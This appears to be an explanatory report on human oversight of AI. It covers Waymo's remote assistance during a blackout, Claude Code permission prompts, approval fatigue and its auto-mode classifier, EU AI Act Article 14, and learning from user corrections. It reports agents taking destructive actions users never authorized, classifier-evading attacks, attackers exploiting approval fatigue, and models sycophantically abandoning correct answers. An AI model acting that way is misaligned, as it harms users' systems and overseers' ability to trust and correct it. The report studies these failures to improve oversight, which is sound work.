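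This calculation assumes that cars run into trouble independently. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

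In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, during which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and crews had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped repeatedly. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

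Stopping is usually a safe response to uncertainty, but hundreds of stopped cars can be a hazard. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED, 2026) reported that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

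If 70 agents spend 30 seconds on each request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 500 cars request help within the same minute, the last one waits about three and a half minutes, assuming that no other city's cars need help. Waiting cars can also block others and create more requests. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that clearing them might require moving certain cars first. An agent who treats each car as a separate case may not see which one to move first.

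Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote staff. Enough backup to answer 500 simultaneous requests without a queue would be expensive. It would take 500 agents, about seven times the normal number, and the extra 430 would be idle on most days.

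Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions from its cars. It began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. This fits the ask-or-act rule, which, unlike a fixed instruction to seek confirmation, accounts for the higher cost of delay when the queue is longer. In the example with the cones, a five-minute wait would cost the four people $6.67, more than the $4 expected loss from acting alone, so the car should go ahead.

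With fewer requests for help, the cars also make more decisions without human help during a power cut, when traffic is unusual and their calibration has been tested less. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives told the city's supervisors that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but they could not say how many people it had added.

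## A human approves each step: permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. In Manual mode, it asks the user for permission before most actions that could change something. These prompts depend on the type of action, whereas a Waymo car asks for help when it meets something ambiguous. The user has to approve a routine test in the same way as a command that would delete a database, and nearly all the requests are harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped making Manual mode the default for individual and team subscribers, after a study in which people let most dangerous commands through.

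### What the user sees

Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt a user sees before Claude Code runs a project's tests. It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can refuse or approve the command in one of three ways: just this once, with no more questions about this kind of command, or with a switch to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

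A user who rejects a step can add a comment, which the agent reads before it continues. Choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project. One keypress can prevent similar prompts for months, though the rule doesn't change the model's weights.

Judging a permission prompt well can require comparing the command with the user's original request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To catch this, a reviewer has to notice that the command applies to the shared server.

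### How often users say yes

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them. Anthropic concludes that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans isn't quite fair either, because a plan contains many decisions. If users objected to each decision 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 decisions. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a change, since the menu option is "No, keep planning".

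Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (a command typed to the operating system). As of June, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Nobody reviews the actions that these settings allow to run without a prompt.

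People who must approve many requests, most of them harmless, pay less attention over time, a problem usually called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability of agents that ask for confirmation. It also cites Google DeepMind work in which researchers expect attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately, or to present harmless-looking summaries to a reviewer who trusts the system.

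### One dangerous command per session

To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

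They blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a human paying this much attention adds very little as a second check.

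Testers also got worse over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers blocked so few commands near the start. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, may explain part of that, and so may lack of interest in the task.

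The testers may have read less carefully than ordinary users because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Other features of the study could have made them look better than real users. People who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and every session contained a planted danger, which is probably more than most users encounter.

The decline within sessions is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to insert the command. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects which people were left by then rather than fatigue.

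Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more finished code changes. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked during the study. That number matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably still do better than the testers in a fairer test. The 13.6% is also a poor estimate of how well developers protect their own projects.

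Anthropic's other comparison with human approval used real sessions from May and June. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. A model graded the sessions, and the comparison left out unflagged sessions.

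### What a catch costs

The time a person spends clicking for each dangerous command caught is

$$\text{hours per catch} = \frac{t}{3600 \times q \times s}$$

where *t* is the number of seconds per prompt, *q* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, and *s* is the share of dangerous prompts that the person blocks. Nobody has published a reliable value of *q* for ordinary use. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The first three rows use the study's catch rates and an assumed ten seconds per prompt, and the last row is an invented careful reviewer:

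| Reviewer | Seconds per prompt | Share of dangers blocked | Prompts per catch | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 10 | 17% | 5,900 | 16 |
| Average tester | 10 | 13.6% | 7,400 | 20 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 10 | 5% | 20,000 | 56 |
| Careful reviewer | 60 | 90% | 1,100 | 19 |

The careful reviewer takes six times as long per prompt as the average tester and catches nearly seven times as many dangers, so both spend about the same time per catch. But few users would keep reading that carefully, because 1,000 prompts would take almost 17 hours, compared with less than three for the tester, and 999 of the prompts would be harmless.

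At $20 an hour, the wage in the report's earlier examples, 20 hours cost about $410 and 56 hours about $1,100. By the ask-or-act rule from the Waymo case, even careless approval is worth the time if the average dangerous command would do more damage than that, and deleting a company's live database easily could. This estimate ignores the effect of interruptions on a programmer's concentration, and programmers usually earn more than $20 an hour. Still, the case for removing prompts depends mainly on having a better check to replace them.

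With that check in place, a user who also keeps the prompts would have to click for about 490 hours to stop one danger that the classifier had allowed. This estimate uses the same assumptions, and it is rough because it is based on only six extra catches in the study.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first applies fixed rules. Actions that only read or search files run without review because they can't change anything. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect them with version control, which records every change. A user's narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode ignores any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

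Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to a classifier, which is also a language model. In the version Anthropic described in March, it first gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Because most actions pass the first check, the slower one adds little computation overall. The classifier works from written criteria, such as rules against destroying data or sending it outside the company, whereas the Atari Blocker had to learn from hours of human decisions.

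The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A person at a permission prompt sees the command alongside a description that Anthropic withholds from the classifier.

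When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry and takes none of the user's time.

Anthropic measured how the two stages trade one kind of error for another. Safe actions came from 10,000 uses of Claude Code by its own staff. For dangerous ones, it collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized:

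| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20, but more than doubles the misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the full system blocks about five safe actions for every dangerous one it stops. The filter alone would block about 90.

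The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the usual starting mode on every plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps a week later for the same three plans. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

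### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode soon after its release. They wrote 128 tasks that made the user's aim clear but left it unclear how far the agent could go. For example, a request might not specify which of several systems it applied to. The agent took 253 actions that changed something during these tasks, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with an answer key. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

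More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because the fixed rules allow their category. This explains only some of the misses. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Both error rates are far higher than Anthropic's figures. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to a fundamentally different workload and don't consider the two sets of results contradictory.

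The available tests asked the classifier to catch very different things:

| Test | What auto mode had to stop | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial leaks | 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic with Apollo Research | Artificial attacks designed to get past the classifier | 7%, after fixes |
| Anthropic, tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
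| Anthropic, staff sessions | 52 real actions beyond what the user authorized | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Unauthorized actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, shared one set of attacks with Anthropic and withheld another. The classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks across both sets. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, the miss rate fell to 7%. These changes came after Ji and colleagues' test, so their 81% figure may no longer hold for the current version.

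The low miss rates come mostly from cases where the command itself looks dangerous. The classifier has more trouble judging whether the user agreed to the command. In most of the misses among the 52 staff cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent then forcibly overwrote the PR's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Ji and colleagues built their whole test around this kind of gap between what the user asks for and what the agent does.

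Asking the user is also most useful when a request is ambiguous, because the user knows what "clean up" meant and a classifier can't tell from the command. A system that asked only about ambiguous requests, and not about routine tests, would send far fewer prompts. But it would have to recognise ambiguous requests, and the classifier's misses suggest that the classifier often doesn't. Ji and colleagues didn't report how well people do on their tasks, so their result can't be compared with the testers' 13.6%.

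### Interrupting instead of approving

Users can also supervise an agent by watching its work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' habits changed with experience while Manual mode was still the default. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. The share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which they interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

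Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. Users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let actions run without approval can step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favorably, under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

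Neither interpretation shows whether the interruptions catch dangerous actions. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for half a million interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% of cases the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. An expert may interrupt often and still fail to stop a command that deletes the wrong data, because it has already run by the time it appears on the screen.

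That risk is tolerable when the user can undo the damage. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that rate, a session of 500 actions would still include about four irreversible ones. An agent that sends customer emails would take many more.

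Someone also has to be present to interrupt an agent. In early 2026, half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. Auto mode lets agents work for hours. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. They can reject the code then, but they can't take back any messages the agents sent overnight.

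Claude Code can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. As with Waymo's cars, this helps only if the questions come at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's may not.

### Better support for overseers, or fewer prompts

The case for removing permission prompts is that people ignore them and a classifier does better. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that people ignore prompts but draw a different conclusion. They argue that developers ask users to oversee agents without giving them the means, and that overseeing agents gradually erodes the skills it requires.

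The second part of the argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the operators of automated systems, *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system can do by itself, the less its operator practises and the less the operator knows about the system's current state. The operator is then least prepared when the system most needs help. A programmer who has approved an agent's work for a year may have written little code in that time, and may be slow to understand a failure in code that nobody on the team wrote.

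Auto mode can create the same situation. It returns to the user after the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions that look dangerous, and by then the user may not have followed the session for hours. Good information about what the agent tried and why the classifier stopped it would matter more then than in any routine prompt.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to help overseers. Some make the user think before clicking, for example by recording a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or by answering a question such as what they are assuming when they approve. Others protect attention. An agent can finish a unit of work and present all its changes together, and an employer can enforce breaks or rotate people between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, and responding to misses with a break or retraining. The tester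 study measured attention the same way, with one planted command per person.

The study suggests that breaks alone won't help much. Even if rest had kept everyone catching dangerous commands at the early-session rate, testers would still have missed about 83% of them. Presenting changes together is more promising because users do object to plans, but that evidence has the weaknesses already described. Reviewing changes only after the agent has made them is also too late to prevent irreversible ones. Separate experiments have studied structured help, in which other AI systems point out what deserves attention.

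Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't test their proposals on people overseeing agents. They concede that early evidence suggests users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that monitoring how long people take over each review is a form of workplace surveillance. They also answer the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, so its user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds.

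They also raise a problem for any company that trains on approvals. Tired users approve quickly, and if developers count those approvals as success, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful review even less likely. They suggest checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and give no evidence that it has occurred in a coding agent.

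The two positions partly overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for whatever doesn't need human judgment, and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people can focus on the decisions that need them. They disagree about whether a user who sees few prompts can stay skilled and informed enough to handle the remaining ones. A study could test this by planting dangerous commands among the rare requests that still reach people in auto mode, with and without the proposed support. Until someone runs such a study, the evidence favours replacing routine prompts with a classifier, but there is little evidence about how well people handle the prompts that remain.

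### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

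Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a provider could argue for a classifier backed by a stop button. But the article also sets no minimum share of dangerous requests that overseers must catch. A company could train its staff about automation bias and give them a working override, and the staff might still approve 19 of every 20 dangerous requests after an hour of clicking through prompts.

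Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of writing automation bias, a psychological concept, into the law. They point out that responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between providers, who build the system, and deployers, who use it. Both contribute to approval fatigue, because providers decide how often the software prompts for approval and deployers decide how many hours one person spends responding.

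Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps but doesn't make up for poor attention. If each reviewer missed 86.4% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and their misses were independent, about 75% of errors would still get past both.

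These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, they apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Annex III doesn't list coding assistants, so the article wouldn't automatically cover Claude Code. It could still apply to a company that uses a similar agent to screen job applicants, with a recruiter clicking "approve" on each rejection.

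## The user corrects the answer: learning from follow-up messages

A user asks an AI assistant for a company's revenue and gets the figure for 2023. She replies, "no, I meant the 2024 figures", and the assistant gives those instead. The operator didn't pay her to check the first answer, and her reply describes the problem more precisely than a thumbs-down would. Several research groups have tried to train models on such replies so that later users don't have to make the same correction. But some users are mistaken, many corrections suit only the person who made them, and satisfied users rarely write anything.

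### Who benefits from the correction

The model can correct its next answer because the words "2024 figures" are now part of the conversation. As with the bank's chatbot, the next user doesn't benefit unless the operator stores the correction in memory or trains the model on it.

A note in memory such as "prefers the latest year" helps one user, while a weight update changes the answer for everyone who asks a similar question, including people who did want 2023. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether corrections from real conversations should apply to all future users with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments.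 On this estimate, about half of corrections don't belong in shared weights.

Users often correct a model in their follow-up messages. Jin, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025). About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request with some feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

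### Self-distillation, step by step

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these replies without a reward model or ratings. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to imitate itself, answering as it would if it had already seen the user's reply.

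1. The model gives an answer *y* to a conversation *x*.
2. The user sends a reply *o*.
3. The software gives the same model the original conversation again, this time with the reply inserted as a "future user message" that should guide the answer.
4. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software computes how probable each token of the old answer is now, and compares this with its original probability.
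5. Training makes tokens that lost probability less likely in future, and tokens that gained probability more likely.

The training signal for token *i* is called its advantage:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the token's original probability, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is its probability given the reply. Both take the earlier tokens of the answer as given. Suppose the first answer was "Revenue in 2023 was $40 million". With invented probabilities, three of its tokens might score like this:

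| Token | Original probability | Probability given the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| $40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The model gets no penalty for "$40" because the software scores that token after the words "Revenue in 2023 was", and $40 million is the correct figure for 2023. The update therefore targets the choice of year. A single thumbs-down on the whole answer couldn't show that the year was the mistake.

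Training can also use the probabilities of all the tokens the model might have written. The objective is then to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i)$$

Here *P*<sub>i</sub> is the model's full set of probabilities for token *i* without the reply, and *Q*<sub>i</sub> is the set with it. KL divergence measures how far one set is from the other, and *Q*<sub>i</sub> stays fixed during the update. If 2023 and 2024 are the only possible years, their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 without the reply and 0.05 and 0.95 with it. The divergence at that token is 1.14, and training pushes it towards zero. In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the simpler version with advantages, which they prove gives the same update on average.

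The revenue example also shows a risk. The first question didn't name a year, so the update trains the model to assume 2024 for everyone. In an example from the paper, the user asked for "YES or NO" and complained when the model answered "YES, water is wet". That correction is safer to generalise because the original request already contained the instruction.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the method. They assume that users choose replies according to how much they value the answer, and that the model updates on a reply as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would. The average advantage of a whole answer then equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term that also depends on the answer, so a higher advantage doesn't always mean a higher reward. More importantly, the reward measures what the user who wrote the reply values, and a user with a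 false belief may value an answer that agrees with it.

### What training on old conversations achieved

The main experiment used real users' replies, but from logs. WildChat's users had free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues took 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback, which yielded about 50,000 replies. They then repeated the training with 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were:

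| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest, and most of them shrink or disappear without the selection. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts, which test mathematics and coding. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers directly halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying them.

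The logs weren't ideal for the method because older GPT models had written the answers, so the team was adjusting Qwen's probabilities for text Qwen hadn't produced. A company training its current model on users' conversations with that model wouldn't have this problem.

In a second set of experiments, the team updated the model during the conversations, but language models played the users. One simulated user wanted concise, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions (about three updates), a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's over 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new ones. However, the judge was another copy of the model that played the user, and the team had instructed it to ignore factual correctness. The experiment shows that a model can pick up a style quickly, but it doesn't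 show that the model's answers stay accurate.

### Rewriting answers and extracting lessons

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In its first version, the model uses the user's feedback to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer. Training then makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. The model also receives a "persona", which summarizes in up to five points how the user likes it to respond, based on their earlier messages.

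The second version covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model that is given the persona scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair.

The user messages came from WildChat, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to avoid training on GPT's outputs. In the training data, a user's complaint therefore follows an answer the user never saw. They tested the trained models on later conversations, and OpenAI's o3 model judged whether the user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on rewrites. Training on answers regenerated without the feedback reached 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for less than a third of the gain. In a small study, ten people preferred the model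 trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

The team had no suitable human conversations for reasoning, so it simulated users who pointed out the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had already identified the errors, so the simulated users' complaints were far more reliable than a typical user's.

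Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, collect lessons from many interactions before they train. The model plays a game without knowing the rules, then adds what it has inferred about the rules and good strategies to a list of lessons. A copy of the model with the list in its prompt then serves as the teacher for the model without it, using the same kind of KL objective as self-distillation. The cycle repeats with the improved model.

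This design allows a direct comparison of memory and weight updates. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one model solved 7.5% of test maps without lessons, 18.2% with lessons in its prompt and 21.4% after training on them. Lessons in the prompt stopped helping as the list filled the available space. Raw records of past games helped much less, with the model solving 10.9% of maps when they were in the prompt and 7.8% after training on them. A small model also learned more from its own lessons than from those of a larger one. However, human users can be mistaken about what went wrong, whereas the game's feedback on whether a move hit a wall is accurate.

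The experiments differ in where the feedback came from and whether training happened during use:

| Experiment | Source of feedback | Updated during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, general training | Real users, from logs | No |
| Self-distillation, personal style | Users simulated by language models | Yes, in simulation |
| RLHI, general training | Real users, from logs with new answers | No |
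| RLHI, mathematics | Simulated users | No |
| Online Experiential Learning | Text from two games | In rounds, between sets of games |

None of these groups updated a model that real users were using at the time, as Cursor does with its code editor.

### Vague replies and silent users

The evidence on how much follow-up messages help is mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write better ones, with or without the complaint. They then trained small models on these new answers. For Vicuna, using the complaints in WildChat raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On the longer and more complex questions of WildBench, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it worse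 at following clear instructions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They asked models to improve faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, and the smaller one in 53% with and 26% without. They argue that earlier studies undervalued feedback because they used language models as judges. When the larger model fixed the problem only with feedback, a language-model judge preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time.

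This could explain part of the loss that Liu and colleagues found, since GPT-4 graded their models. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a language model to decide whether an answer had fixed the issue, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. It also judged new answers by whether they addressed the user's feedback, which favours a model that was given that feedback, even if the user was wrong.

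The judges' weakness also matters for RLHI, which uses a reward model to discard rewrites that score below the original. Quality filtering raised RLHI's gain on the user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4, so most of the benefit depends on the filter. If reward models share the judges' weakness, the filter may also remove corrections that only the user could have supplied.

Some replies are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" They train a model to predict which answers draw which comments, then ask it for an answer that would draw a favourable comment. This avoids turning an ambiguous comment into a number, but it doesn't show what the user wanted.

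Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request or to encourage it to continue. Training on praise without checking the request could therefore weaken a model's safeguards.

Silence is harder to interpret, because a user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Self-distillation can't use the last answer in a conversation, because no reply follows it. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback had only one answer, so it can't learn from them. When the user changes the subject, the advantages in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples stay close to zero but are sometimes slightly positive, so a user who ignores a bad answer and moves on may slightly reinforce it without meaning to.

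Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried to learn from users who write nothing. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid crowdworkers and tracked their gaze by webcam. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the predictions remain quite uncertain.

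### When the user is wrong

A user might insist that a company's 2024 revenue was $50 million after the model has correctly said $48 million. Researchers test how models respond to corrections by objecting to both right and wrong answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models switched from a right answer to a wrong one after an objection 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When their first answer was wrong, the same objections led them to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

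Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, finds that a break-even rule determines whether objections help overall. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions, abandons a share *c* of its right answers and repairs a share *r* of its wrong ones, objecting to every answer improves accuracy when

$$(1-a) \times r > a \times c$$

Given the two small models' rates, this holds only if their first answers are right less than about a quarter of the time. Real users don't object to every answer, but if the first model were right 90% of the time, they would have to be about 30 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one for their objections to help on balance.

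The rates also depend on how much the model can write before it settles on an answer. Lee found that when Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens, objections left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. An objection that contains information, such as "I meant 2024", should also help more than a bare "are you sure?"

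Larger models still give way, but in different ways. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 tests on eleven frontier models. The models most affected when a user asserted the opposite answer were not generally those most affected when a user only questioned the answer. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. In *FIGS* (2026), every tested model broke the rule on resisting pressure more often than any other sycophancy rule. Grok 4.6 broke it least, in 54 of about 390 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke it most, in 178. A prompt that the benchmark calls "factual" lowered every model's overall rate of sycophantic failures. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a comparison of 60 models, found that newer models hold their position more often than older ones.

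Standing by a correct answer helps only if the user notices that the model disagrees. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models' answers averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three disputed the user's mistake. Only an explicit refutation reliably corrected the beliefs of English and German speakers. A user who overlooks the refutation may repeat the mistaken objection, which then enters the logs as another correction.

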